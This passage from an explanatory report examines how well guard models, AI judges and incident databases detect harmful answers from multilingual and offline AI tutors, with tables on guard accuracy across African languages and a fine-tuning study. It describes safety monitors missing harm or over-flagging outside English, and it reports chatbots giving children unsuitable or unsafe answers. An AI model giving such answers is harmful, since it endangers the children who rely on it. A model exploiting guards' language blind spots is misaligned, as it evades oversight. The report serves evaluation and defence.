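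The new detector's high score also calls for caution, because every harmful request in the dataset is paired with a refusal and every harmless one with a helpful answer. The detector receives both the request and the answer, so it could score well by identifying harmful requests without using the answer.

### Garbled answers and translation

Even if a tester detects every refusal correctly, the refusal rate does not show how many of the other answers are harmful. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorted answers into harmful, refused and "deflected", which covers off-target answers and apparent misunderstandings. Across 16 models, the average refusal rate fell from 78.1 percent in English to 62.7 percent in six African languages. A tester who counted every other answer as compliance would report that compliance rose from about 22 to 37 percent. Most of that rise came from deflected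 answers, which went from 6.1 to 20.1 percent, while harmful answers rose only from 15.8 to 17.2 percent.

Azime and colleagues had a judge model score safety and language quality separately. They instructed it to give no credit to responses that avoided harm only by being incoherent. The eight-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model scored 74.1 out of 100 for language quality in English and 8.4 in the African languages. Its safety score fell from 76.0 to 32.2, and Gemma 4's fell from 87.5 to 68.5.

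Translating answers back into English, as Hawkins and colleagues did, lets a tester use an English-language judge. But the judge then scores the translation rather than the original answer, and translation software may turn a muddled answer into fluent English or drop the detail that made it dangerous. The method is most useful as a second check on answers that another scorer has passed.

### Guards outside English

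A guard that reads the original language avoids the translation step, but only if it understands that language. Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *UbuntuGuard* with conversations based on questions from African teachers, health workers, lawyers and other experts. AI models wrote a set of local rules for each question, along with one conversation that obeyed the rules and one that broke them. The team then translated everything into ten African languages. The table gives F1 scores for some of the guards and one ordinary chat model.

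| Model (billions of weights) | All in English | African-language conversation, English rules | All in the African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8) | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3Guard (8) | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| PolyGuard (7) | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| CultureGuard (8) | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20) | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| Llama 3.1, not a guard (8) | 96.2 | 77.3 | 69.7 |

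The first four guards use fixed categories of harm that may not match the local rules in the test, which partly explains their low scores. The mismatch does not explain why most of them did worse in languages other than English. The conversations were also synthetic, and people checked only a sample of the translations, in four languages.

PolyGuard scored slightly higher in the African languages than in English, but its English score was low. *PolyGuard* (2025) reports training on 1.91 million interactions in 17 languages, none of which Abdullahi and colleagues list as African. *X-Guard* (2025) reports that another multilingual guard's safety labels were correct 81.6 percent of the time in Portuguese, 61.2 percent in Luganda and 59.1 percent in Māori. A guard may therefore mislabel about two in five texts in a language it is said to support.

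In Azime and colleagues' test, half the requests were harmful, so guessing would give an F1 of about 50. Nearly half the guards scored 53.1 or lower in the African languages. Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly missed harm, which would give a school using them false reassurance. The others mostly flagged harmless requests, so a school using them would see ordinary questions blocked. A general model with nine billion weights and extra training on African languages scored 90.6, which suggests that knowing the language can matter more than being built as a guard. The team also trained a guard with only 270 million weights, small enough to run beside a main model on a laptop. They describe it as competitive with the nine-billion-weight ShieldGemma, but ShieldGemma's average was only 53.1, close to the score from guessing.

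Guard models can also fail on particular subjects. Researchers found that three Llama Guard models struggled to identify unsafe requests related to education, the subject a school would need them to handle.

A humanitarian test in Farsi shows that an answer can look harmless and still be dangerous in context. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* combines Roya Pakzad's scenarios about asylum seekers with guardrail-testing software Daniel Nissani developed at Mozilla.ai. Three hosted models answered the same 30 questions in English and in Farsi. Three guardrails then scored the answers, once with the safety rules written in English and once in Farsi. One author, fluent in both languages, also scored the answers by hand.

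FlowJudge, one of the guards, gave higher scores than the human scorer. For two of the three models, the difference was much larger in Farsi, at 0.93 and 1.18 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.43 for each in English. The scores from Glider, another guard, depended heavily on the language of the rules. When only that language changed, its score for the same answer moved by two points or more in 36 to 53 percent of cases. FlowJudge's scores rarely moved that far, but this may be because it tends to give high scores.

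The guards' explanations were unreliable too. Glider's included objections to names that did not appear in the answer, and FlowJudge's included a false claim that an answer discouraged medical help. A generic rule might also pass an answer that advises someone fleeing their government to contact their embassy, which could lead to their arrest. These results come from 30 scenarios and one human scorer, so they are better evidence of the kinds of mistake guards make than of how often they make them.

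### AI judges and native speakers

A large general-purpose model is usually a better judge than a small guard model. KIDBench used a large model as its judge without calibrating it against experts' scores. Inadequate human checking is also common in multilingual work. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found 650 papers that mention AI judges in a large archive of language research. Only 33 used a model to evaluate outputs in multilingual or low-resource settings, and many of those relied on a single judge.

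Akinode and colleagues had three native speakers of each language label the same answers as the judge, GPT-4.1, without relying on its labels. GPT-4.1 matched the speakers' majority label 79.8 percent of the time in Swahili, 69.5 in Hausa, 66.1 in Chichewa, 60.6 in Yoruba, 57.8 in Igbo and 57.0 in Amharic, an average of 65.1 percent. Two newer judges did only slightly better, with Gemini 3.5 averaging 69.5 percent and Claude Opus 5 averaging 68.2.

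Azime and colleagues report much higher agreement, from 87 to 96 percent in Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba. Their judge was newer still, but the check was also easier because reviewers said whether they agreed with a label the judge had already given. People tend to accept a plausible label they would not have chosen themselves, so the lower figures are probably a better guide to how often a judge and a native speaker would independently choose the same label.

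Some AI judges left many of the most important answers unscored. In Azime and colleagues' trial, Claude Fable 5 failed to return a judgement, or a filter blocked it, in 70.8 percent of cases with harmful requests in African languages. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the rate was 36.3 percent in African languages and 5.2 percent for the same kind of request in English. If a tester drops the missing judgements, the score mostly reflects the milder cases. GPT-5.6 Sol returned nearly all its judgements, which is partly why the team chose it.

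Native speakers are imperfect judges too. They disagree about what counts as harmful, and a few hundred disturbing answers are tiring to read. Azime and colleagues' annotators agreed almost perfectly on which requests were harmful, but this was after the team had asked them to review their labels where agreement was low. It is more useful to test whether readers' ratings and the software's scores show the same *change* between two versions of a model.

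### One fine-tune, read by a guard and by people

Nikkumbh and colleagues ran that test on Tiny Aya, the multilingual model they had adapted on a laptop. They trained it on 600 harmless instructions, each in English, Korean and Chinese, and repeated the training with three random seeds. The original and adapted models then answered 291 harmful requests in those languages and in Swahili, which was not in the training data. A version of Qwen3Guard with four billion weights labelled the answers, and the team counted "unsafe" and "controversial" answers as flagged. They also gave the models harmless requests that sound dangerous.

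Each cell in the table shows the original model's rate in percent, then the average change in percentage points after fine-tuning. An asterisk means the 95 percent interval for the change excludes zero.

| Language | Flagged, harmful requests | Flagged, harmless requests | Refused, harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6.9 / +0.9 | 1.6 / +3.7* | 71.1 / −5.3* |
| Korean | 5.2 / +12.7* | 5.6 / +5.5* | 59.8 / −10.3* |
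| Chinese | 8.6 / +4.4* | 4.8 / +7.5* | 66.3 / −8.1* |
| Swahili | 6.2 / +0.3 | 10.4 / +2.5 | 50.9 / −9.3* |

The Korean rate for harmful requests rose from 5.2 to 17.9 percent, with no detected change in English. Poor Korean training data cannot be the whole explanation, because the rise was about the same when the team removed all the Korean examples. Training on 600 English examples alone raised the Korean rate by 8 percentage points. Someone who adapts a model using only English could make its Korean answers worse and see no change in an English test.

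Three native Korean speakers from outside the team read answers without knowing which version had produced them, and confirmed a smaller rise than the guard had measured. They found rises of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points, about 40 to 75 percent of the guard's 14.1 points for the same training run. Two of them also read answers to 40 English requests and detected no change, which makes it less likely that they simply disliked the adapted model's style.

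A fourth reader, one of the authors, checked two smaller sets of Tiny Aya's answers. On 94 requests, that reader found 1 unsafe answer before fine-tuning and 5 after. On another 145, the reader found 5 before and 11 after. Both counts rose, as in the other readings, but they are too small to rule out chance.

The guard may have reacted partly to the way the adapted model wrote, which could explain why it overstated the change. After adaptation, it flagged 5.5 points more of the model's Korean answers to harmless requests. If that whole increase came from false positives, subtracting it would reduce the rise on harmful requests from 12.7 to 7.2 points, close to what the readers found. But nobody read the answers to the harmless requests, and some of them may really have been worse.

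Swahili had the opposite problem. The guard detected no increase in harm, although refusals had fallen by 9.3 points. The team had required the guard to match their own labels on 80 percent of a sample of about 30 answers per language. It met that threshold in English and Chinese, barely met it in Korean, and missed it in Swahili. No one on the team reads Swahili, so they labelled those answers from English translations. When the team translated the Swahili answers that the guard had passed and judged them again, the flagged rate rose to 17.9 percent for the original model and to between 25 and 29 percent for the adapted ones. This second check could only add flags, and nobody verified the translations. Even so, the higher rates make the guard's finding of no increase in Swahili hard to rely on.

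Nikkumbh and colleagues repeated the experiment on IBM's Granite 4.1. By the guard's count, the rate in Korean rose from 19.2 to 40.3 percent, but only two of the four readers detected a rise. The team calls the rise likely but not established.

The team treats only three findings as confirmatory, meaning that they test predictions made in advance: the Korean rate rose more than the English rate, Swahili refusals fell, and one of the two repairs lowered the Korean rate. The team registered these predictions after seeing the first of three seeds but before evaluating the other two. The outside readings, the harmless-request test and the Granite results are exploratory, and the team did not adjust for the many checks it ran. The uneven rise the guard measured is therefore better tested than the estimate of how far the guard overstates harm, which rests on a few readers and one training run.

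### What the repairs cost

Both repairs used 47 of the original model's refusals. SafeGrad adjusts each training step to conflict less with those refusals. The Korean flagged rate with SafeGrad was 8.4 points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning, but 4.4 points higher than the original model's. The team detected no increase in English over-refusal compared with the original.

The simpler repair, mixing five copies of each refusal into the training data, brought the Korean rate down to 6.2 percent in both runs the team used for this comparison. But the adapted model then refused about 15 percent of harmless English requests, compared with 9.6 percent for the original and 9 to 11 percent with SafeGrad. In Korean, the refusal rate for harmless requests rose from 7.6 percent to between 10.0 and 11.2 percent. When the model is used as a tutor, each added refusal can leave a pupil's reasonable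 question unanswered.

The finding that mixing outperforms SafeGrad is exploratory, and nobody has read the answers from either repair. Mixing trains the model to use explicit refusal wording, which the guard may score as safer even if the answers are no safer. The refusals used in training also came from the same benchmark as the test requests, although the team used different requests for training and testing.

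### Correcting for a guard's mistakes

Someone who knows how often a guard is wrong can correct its count. Suppose it catches a share *s* of harmful answers, called its sensitivity, and wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless ones. (The share of harmless answers it correctly passes, 1 − *f*, is its specificity.) The answers it flags are a mixture of the two:

flagged rate = *s* × true rate + *f* × (1 − true rate)

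*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for the true rate, which gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (flagged rate − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

Suppose a hypothetical guard catches 90 percent of harmful answers and wrongly flags 3 percent of harmless ones. The Korean rate of 5.2 percent before fine-tuning would then be corrected to (0.052 − 0.03) ÷ (0.90 − 0.03), or 2.5 percent. If the guard's error rates stayed the same after fine-tuning, the later rate of 17.9 percent would be corrected to (0.179 − 0.03) ÷ 0.87, or 17.1 percent, a rise of 14.6 points.

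If the new writing style makes the guard wrongly flag 8.5 percent of harmless answers, the corrected rate after fine-tuning becomes (0.179 − 0.085) ÷ (0.90 − 0.085), or 11.5 percent, and the rise is 9.0 points. That is more than a third smaller than the apparent increase, although the guard flagged the same answers.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the judge's error rates from answers that people have labelled. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that a tester can reuse those estimates for another model only by assuming that the judge makes the same errors on both. The Korean results give a reason to doubt that assumption even for two versions of one model, so a careful tester would need labelled answers from both versions, in each language. Thirty labels would be too few for a precise estimate. If the judge agreed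 with people on 24 of them, the true agreement rate could still be anywhere from roughly 60 to 90 percent.

The correction also becomes unreliable when the guard is weak. If a guard catches 40 percent of harmful answers and wrongly flags 30 percent of harmless ones, the formula divides by the difference between those rates, 0.10, so a one-point error in the flagged rate becomes a ten-point error in the result. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that if the guard flags nothing, there is nothing to correct. The flagged rate could be zero because the model is perfectly safe or because the guard cannot read the language of the answers, such as Luganda.

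### What zero failures can mean

A zero from a perfect scorer still leaves some doubt, because the test may have missed the requests on which the model fails. If a model fails at a true rate *q*, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible, at 95 percent confidence:

highest plausible failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

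If a model fails none of 14 tests, the number per language in LSR, the result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 19.3 percent, or nearly one in five similar requests. If it fails none of 440 tests, the number in the benchmark that Hawkins and colleagues used, the limit falls to 0.68 percent, or about 7 failures in 1,000 requests.

The second figure depends on the 440 requests being independent, but they cover only 44 topics, with several requests on each. If a model that handles one request on a topic would always handle the rest, there are effectively 44 tests, and the limit rises to 6.6 percent. The true limit is probably between the two. If the scorer misses half of all failures, the limit for 440 independent tests doubles to about 1.4 percent. The calculation also covers only requests like those in the test, so we can infer little from it about children's questions if the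 benchmark contains none.

A school district would need 299 independent tests without a failure to be 95 percent confident that a model's failure rate is no higher than 1 percent. The tests would have to be in the language its pupils use, and someone who reads that language would have to mark the answers.

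## What incident reports show and miss

A test finds only the failures its questions provoke. Reports of harm from actual use could reveal others, as in aviation, where manufacturers change their designs after investigators examine accidents. Three public databases collect such reports about AI. Contributors send news stories to the AI Incident Database, and its editors decide which to accept. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software to sort news articles for its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The AIAAIC repository also takes submissions from the public. A school that searches all three for the offline tutor it plans to install will probably find nothing, and could mistake this for evidence that the tutor has caused no harm.

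### Why a count is not a rate

The AI Incident Database defines an incident as an event in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. The OECD calls an event an incident only if AI led to harm, and a hazard if it could plausibly lead to harm. If an AI tutor gives a child dangerous advice and the child ignores it, the event would be an incident under the first definition and a hazard under the second.

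Exposure is the opportunity for a harm to occur, such as the number of conversations in which a child mentions self-harm. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A simple classification of AI incident trajectories*, explain that a raw count mixes exposure with two other things, how often harm follows and how often anyone reports it:

recorded incidents = exposure × harms per exposure × share of harms recorded

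How dangerous a system is depends on how often it causes harm for a given amount of use, and the number of incident reports can rise without any clear change in that rate. The US road safety regulator requires companies to report certain crashes involving self-driving cars, and these reports rose 85 percent, from 526 in 2024 to 975 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the cars drove 78 million miles in 2024 and 156 million in 2025. Crashes per million miles therefore went from about 6.7 to 6.3, which is not a clear change given the uncertainty in the mileage. The AI Incident Database had four matching incidents in each year, so someone who relied on it would have missed the increase in crashes.

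Download totals for an offline tutor do not show how much people use it, and nobody has measured how often its conversations cause harm. The share of those harms that reach an incident database is also unknown, though it is probably tiny.

### Six filters between a harm and a record

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass before it appears in a public database. Suppose a child tells an offline AI tutor in Acholi, a Ugandan language, that a relative is hurting them. The tutor advises the child to raise it with the family, and the relative hurts the child again.

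- *Detection.* Someone has to notice the harm, but the child may now be too frightened to tell anyone else.
- *Attribution.* Someone has to connect the harm with the AI system. A teacher who learns of the violence will blame the relative, with good reason, and may never ask what the laptop advised.
- *Recording.* A record has to exist and survive. Some devices store only which lessons a pupil finished, and the school may wipe them between terms.
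- *Disclosure.* The record has to reach a person who reports it. The school has good reasons to keep a child's abuse private.
- *Capture.* A database has to pick up the report. The OECD's monitor draws on a commercial news feed. Some contributors to the AI Incident Database use translation software to search for stories in other languages, but they would be unlikely to find an item on Acholi radio.
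- *Scope.* The report has to fit the database's definition. This one probably would, although an editor might doubt that the tutor's advice led to the injury.

The table gives invented probabilities of passing each filter for the Acholi tutor and for a famous hosted chatbot used in English. Each probability applies only to harms that passed the filters above it.

| Filter | Offline tutor: chance of passing | Left of 1,000 harms | Hosted chatbot: chance of passing | Left of 1,000 harms |
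|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 30% | 300 | 50% | 500 |
| Attribution | 30% | 90 | 60% | 300 |
| Recording | 30% | 27 | 90% | 270 |
| Disclosure | 20% | 5.4 | 20% | 54 |
| Capture | 10% | 0.54 | 60% | 32 |
| Scope | 90% | 0.49 | 90% | 29 |

With these numbers, the database would hold about 29 incidents for the chatbot and an average of 0.5 for the tutor, even though each had harmed 1,000 children. If the harms are independent, the tutor would have a 61 percent chance of having no entry.

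Because the chances multiply, no single improvement would raise the expected number of tutor incidents in the databases by much. If the databases began to follow Acholi media and capture rose to 60 percent, the expected number would still be only about three. If teachers instead learned to ask about the tutor and save the conversation, raising both attribution and recording to 90 percent, it would be about four. With both changes, it would be 26.

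### Asking a question that the evidence can answer

Mengesha and colleagues propose starting with a precise monitoring question instead of a database. The question includes a subject, an opportunity for harm, a risk event and a timeframe, in the form "Among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk event] per [timeframe]?" For the Acholi tutor, a district could ask, "Among primary pupils who tell the tutor that someone is hurting them, how many get an answer that names no safe adult, per school year?" Someone asking about injuries, or about schools instead of pupils, would need different data.

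The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately, ideally using figures from an authoritative reporting system, such as the crash reports. The next best option is a range built from proxies, which are related quantities that someone has measured. For harm, recorded incidents set the lower limit, and a broader class of harm can set the upper one. If no such data exist, experts can suggest a range. The last option is to abstain, which Mengesha and colleagues treat as a finding and recommend when the plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude, for example from 5 harms to more than 500.

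If an analyst can estimate both exposure and harm per exposure, they compare two periods and assign one of four labels. Harm is "escalating" if both measures are rising, and "mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per exposure is falling. It is "concentrating" if exposure is falling but harm per exposure is rising, and "receding" if neither is rising.

The method's result can change with the choice of evidence. Mengesha and colleagues analysed chatbots and self-harm in the United States in two ways and got opposite results. In the first analysis, they estimated that the number of people using chatbots for emotional support rose from 64 million in 2024 to 88 million in 2025. Matching incidents in the OECD's monitor rose much faster, from 8 to 55, so they labelled the trend escalating. In the second, they estimated exposure as the number of conversations with signs of suicidal planning,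 which rose from about 4 million to 12 million. Undesirable answers in those conversations rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, so their share fell from about 60 to 33 percent, and the researchers labelled the trend mitigating.

The second analysis is more convincing because it does not depend on what journalists chose to cover. But it assumes that OpenAI's figures hold for every other chatbot, and nobody could compile such figures for an offline tutor. Mengesha and colleagues also give the mitigating label a probability of only 58.6 percent.

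Comparing trends cancels out a reporting bias only if the bias stays the same. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), the bias can change because public attention to AI brings in more reports and because growing familiarity makes each failure less newsworthy. A school district that opened a line for complaints about its AI tutors would also record a sudden rise in incidents, even if the tutors had become safer.

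The district's question cannot be answered for now. There are no reports to set a useful lower limit, and nobody knows the upper limit, which is the number of pupils who confide in the tutor.

### What 1,331 incidents involving children contain

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compiles 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed someone under 18 or plausibly could have. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. The incidents involve many systems besides chatbots, including social media feeds, image generators, toys, robots and driverless taxis.

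Jiao and colleagues gave each incident one code for harm to the individual child, one for wider harm to society, and one for the failure most directly involved. Two people coded the incidents independently, then settled their disagreements. On a sample of 150, their agreement before discussion was 0.73 for harms and 0.67 for failures on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. The usual threshold for firm conclusions is 0.80, so the researchers call their findings about failures provisional.

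The most common individual harms were to a child's dignity and identity, with 475 incidents. Of these, 316 involved sexualisation and 131 sexual exploitation, together a third of the whole collection. In one case, pupils in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used an app to make fake nude images of their classmates. Psychological harms came next, with 409 incidents, including 79 of compulsive use and 69 of self-harm. Another 135 incidents involved a loss of autonomy, and 85 involved physical harm. Misinformation was the main harm to the child in only six. In 112 cases, the reports had too little detail to assign any individual harm.

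The table groups the incidents by their main failure.

| Type of failure | Incidents | Share | Largest components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment and governance | 779 | 58.5% | Use that broke the norms of its setting (398), broken rules (227), over-reliance or misleadingly human-like design (146) |
| Misuse | 297 | 22.3% | Malicious use (228) |
| Model or technical fault | 196 | 14.7% | Unreliable behaviour (128), fabrication (47) |
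| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4.4% | Almost all leaks of private information |

Jiao and colleagues conclude that testing the model is necessary but cannot predict the kinds of harm to children that people most often document.

### Whether model tests matter less

Jiao and colleagues attribute only about one incident in seven to a faulty model. This is not a reason for schools to worry less about testing models, partly because of how the researchers classified the failures. For example, a chatbot that Snap added to an app popular with teenagers discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. The researchers classify this as a failure of context, not of the model. Yet tests such as KIDBench and KORA measure what a model tells a child, and could have caught the problem before launch.

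The classification can also err in the other direction. At a school near Baltimore, software mistook a pupil's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the pupil. The coders counted this as a technical fault, although Jiao and colleagues attribute its severity to a procedure that sent in police without a person checking first. Allowing only one main failure per incident hides such combinations of technical and procedural failures. The low agreement between coders affects the broad totals less, because they disagreed most over categories in the same group, such as broken norms and broken rules.

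Selection matters more, because model faults may be less likely to be reported than other failures. In the databases, deployment, governance and misuse failures outnumber model faults by 1,076 to 196, or 5.5 to 1. If model faults were 5.5 times less likely to reach the databases, the two groups would be equally common in reality. A difference that large is plausible. Fake nude images that circulate through a school can lead to police investigations, while a child who gets a frightening answer from an AI tutor may close the laptop and tell no one. Jiao and colleagues themselves warn that dependency, subtle persuasion and other slow harms seldom produce a reportable event.

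The collection also comes mostly from English-language reporting, and the researchers did not record the country of each incident. It therefore cannot show whether model faults are more common where models work worse, as the tests in Hausa and Twi suggest. Developers test popular models heavily in English before release, which may partly explain why English-language news reports relatively few model faults. The researchers also did not record whether any of the systems had passed a benchmark, so the counts cannot confirm the "safe by benchmark" half of their title.

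The finding does support the narrower conclusion that testing a model's answers cannot prevent every harm. Many of the children in these incidents never used the system that harmed them, so no test of its conversations with users would have protected them. Jiao and colleagues therefore recommend more kinds of testing, including tests of whole conversations and assessments of each school deployment. For someone choosing a text-only tutor, the psychological harms are more relevant than the largest category, harms to dignity. Most of the dignity cases involve sexual depictions of children, which such a tutor is less likely to produce than an image generator.

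Even the number of incidents is approximate, since 86 percent come from the OECD's monitor, which groups articles about the same event only if they appear within four days of each other. One case can therefore produce several entries. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for chatbot-related self-harm in the United States in 2025, they found 77 matches, but only three individual cases after removing duplicates and general articles about the problem. Jiao and colleagues excluded duplicates but acknowledge that related events may still appear separately.

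### Where the reports come from

Africa has over a sixth of the world's population. *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety* (Iradukunda, 2026) reports that between February 2020 and July 2026, African countries accounted for an average of about 1.3 percent of incidents in the OECD's monitor and 4.2 percent in the AI Incident Database. Most of the African incidents were deepfakes, scams and fraud, which are easier to discover than harm inside a school or clinic. The AI Incident Database scans African news sites and fact-checking services, so Iradukunda attributes the gap mainly to harms that never become public. Lower use of AI may also explain part of the gap, but nobody has the data on exposure to AI needed to separate the two causes.

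The skew extends beyond Africa. In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) found that 424 of the 905 incidents in AIAAIC's records from May 2024, or 46.9 percent, concerned the United States alone, while 21 concerned India. In the AI Incident Database, four named people had submitted about half of all incidents, and the most common sources were American and British news outlets. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) note in *From Incidents to Insights* that the database's entries come almost exclusively from English-language media, and they warn that such records usually reflect reporting behaviour more than actual events.

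Large companies also attract more coverage than small ones. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, lists as a limitation that large, English-speaking AI companies are overrepresented. A firm such as Crane AI Labs could have no recorded incidents because its models are safe, because few people use them, or because no journalist has written about them.

### Who must report, and from when

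Mandatory reporting could get around the news media. The table shows the main duties in Europe and the United States.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents, to national authorities | Probably December 2027, in practice, for most education tools |
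| California's SB 53 | A few developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A few developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control | 2027 |

Article 73 comes closest to covering schools. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) gave August 2026 as the article's starting date, but a later law, the AI Omnibus, changed the Act's timetable in July 2026. The National Law Review lists education among the uses whose high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the delay as covering most of the duties in Chapter III. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so the delay may not apply to it. But providers have to report only if their systems count as high-risk, so Article 73 is unlikely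 to have much effect on stand-alone education tools before December 2027.

An offline tutor in Uganda would fall outside all four duties. The American laws cover only a handful of companies, and Article 55 covers only the most capable models, which are far more capable than any that run on a school laptop. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* explains that the AI Act applies to companies anywhere in the world, but only if they place AI on the EU market. A Ugandan company that adapts a model for Ugandan schools is not placing AI on that market.

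The EU AI Act's incident-reporting rules might not cover an offline AI tutor in a European school. The Act's high-risk list covers particular uses in education, such as evaluating what pupils have learned, so a tutor that only explains lessons may not qualify. If the tutor does qualify, a "serious incident" must involve something like death, serious harm to health or a breach of fundamental rights. An answer that frightens a child would usually not count. Because the tutor runs offline, the provider can report a serious incident only if someone tells it what happened.

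Reports that are filed may go to different regulators. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that when one company makes both a general-purpose model and a system built on it, the AI Office now supervises the system and receives serious incident reports about it. If a different company adapts the model, its reports go to a national authority. Mengesha and colleagues add that no one has a duty to combine the reports or publish them. Suppose ten companies in ten countries adapt the same open model and each reports one similar failure. Each authority would have only one case, so they could all miss the pattern that points to the original model.

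### Proposals for the countries these laws miss

Mengesha and colleagues wrote in spring 2026 that no other jurisdiction required or encouraged reports of AI incidents. In India, for example, Agarwal and Nene (2025) find in *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* that the telecommunications, cybersecurity and data protection rules deal mainly with attacks and data breaches. A harmful answer from a model on an offline laptop is not an attack or a data breach. Agarwal and Nene propose adding AI failures to the existing telecommunications rules and naming an existing government body to collect the reports. They suggest that other countries without a general AI law do the same in their own sectors. For AI school tutors, the obvious body would be the education ministry, and Ethiopia's is already introducing such a tool.

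In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, Agarwal and Nene also call for common reporting standards led by the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for digital technology, with priority for developing countries. Shared standards would make reports comparable, but would not help a teacher recognise a failure. Agarwal and Nene also suggest that AI applications report incidents automatically, but software that cannot detect a bad answer in Acholi would not report it.

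African proposals put more weight on local capacity. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* calls for an African AI safety institute and for early warning systems with benchmarks in at least 25 African languages. Iradukunda wants governments to fund national monitoring and asks local researchers, journalists and civil society groups to submit what they find. These contributors can get a case through the early filters much more easily than a database editor abroad, because they can speak to the teacher and read the conversation.

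Jiao and colleagues propose adding details about children to existing reporting schemes, including the child's age band, the setting, and whether the child had used the system or only appeared in its output. A report about an adapted open model would also need to give the language, the original model and the exact file on the device. Without these details, the developer could not reproduce the failure, and nobody could tell whether it came from the original training, the fine-tuning or the compression.

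## Checks that work without watching users

A ministry that cannot rely on incident reports can still examine the software. Verifying a file means confirming that a device holds a particular set of weights. Verifying a system means testing the answers it produces using those weights and the same instructions, guard, settings and hardware that pupils will have. Verifying use means finding out what happens once the system is in schools. A system with the right weights can still give bad answers, and one that does well in the ministry's tests can reach a school without its guard.

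The table matches each check to the premise it tests in the inference from a passed test to a safe classroom.

| Check | What it verifies | Premise it tests | Who can run it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File hash | File | The running model is the tested one | Anyone with the file and a trusted reference | Minutes per device |
| Acceptance test | System | The tests covered these users and this language | Adapter, ministry, school network | Writing questions and reading answers |
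| Repeat test | System | The model still behaves as it did when tested | Whoever made or received the change | Reading the answers again |
| Native-speaker panel | System | The scores track harm in this language | Anyone who can recruit and pay readers | Days of paid reading |
| Testers posing as pupils | Use | The running model is the tested one, and failures reach someone | Ministry or outside group, with the school's consent | Travel and staff time |
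| Guard on the device | Use | None in advance, but it can catch some failures as they happen | Deployer | Memory, delay, wrongly blocked questions |
| Delayed log | Use | Failures reach someone | Deployer | Staff to read it, and children's privacy |

### Is it the same file?

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code. The common SHA-256 function produces a 64-character code, and changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different one. To check a model on a laptop, someone runs a free program on the model file and compares the result with a published code. The check works offline if the published code is on paper.

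In *smart-tutor-adtc-2026*, the developer edwardafd publishes such a code for an offline maths and science tutor meant for African secondary schools. The tutor is a fine-tuned Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, compressed to a file of 986,047,872 bytes. If a memory card corrupts the file, or a school still has an older version, the file's code will not match the published one.

A matching hash shows that the file is identical to the listed one, but not how the model behaves. The tutor works only in English, and its published evaluation consists of 30 maths and science questions, with no safety test. Its behaviour can also change without changing the model file's hash. Its score rose from 27 to 29 out of 30 after edwardafd added two sentences to the system instruction. Two schools with identical model files but different instructions could get different answers, so a ministry's list should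 also include hashes for the instruction, guard and application. The ministry should keep that list itself, because anyone who can replace a file on a download page can probably replace the hash beside it.

A hash also cannot show that one model descends from another, because any fine-tuning or compression changes the hash completely. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods that might. Watermarks are hidden marks that a developer builds into the weights, and heritage inference compares the weights of two models to judge whether they are related. If Google found a fault in Gemma, these methods could help it find the adapted versions whose users need a warning.

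Neither watermarks nor heritage methods are ready for this. Compression, fine-tuning and merging can make watermarks undetectable. Heritage methods do not yet handle merged models, such as Crane AI Labs' primary school model, and mapping a site the size of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. For now, it is much less work to require whoever adapts a model to name the original and publish the hashes of both files.

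### How does the whole system answer?

In an acceptance test, the buyer sets a pass mark, then runs the complete system on the hardware people will use and asks it a fixed set of questions. In *Offline-First Quantized AI*, Okenla, John and colleagues (2026) came close to this when they tested an offline Android assistant for maternal health from HelpMum Africa in Nigeria. Doctors wrote 150 questions at four levels of urgency, from routine education to emergencies. For each question, they listed the facts and advice a good answer needed and the errors that would make it dangerous. Three clinicians scored the answers from 0 to 4 on five qualities. An answer passed if it averaged at least 3.2 and no clinician had flagged a critical error.

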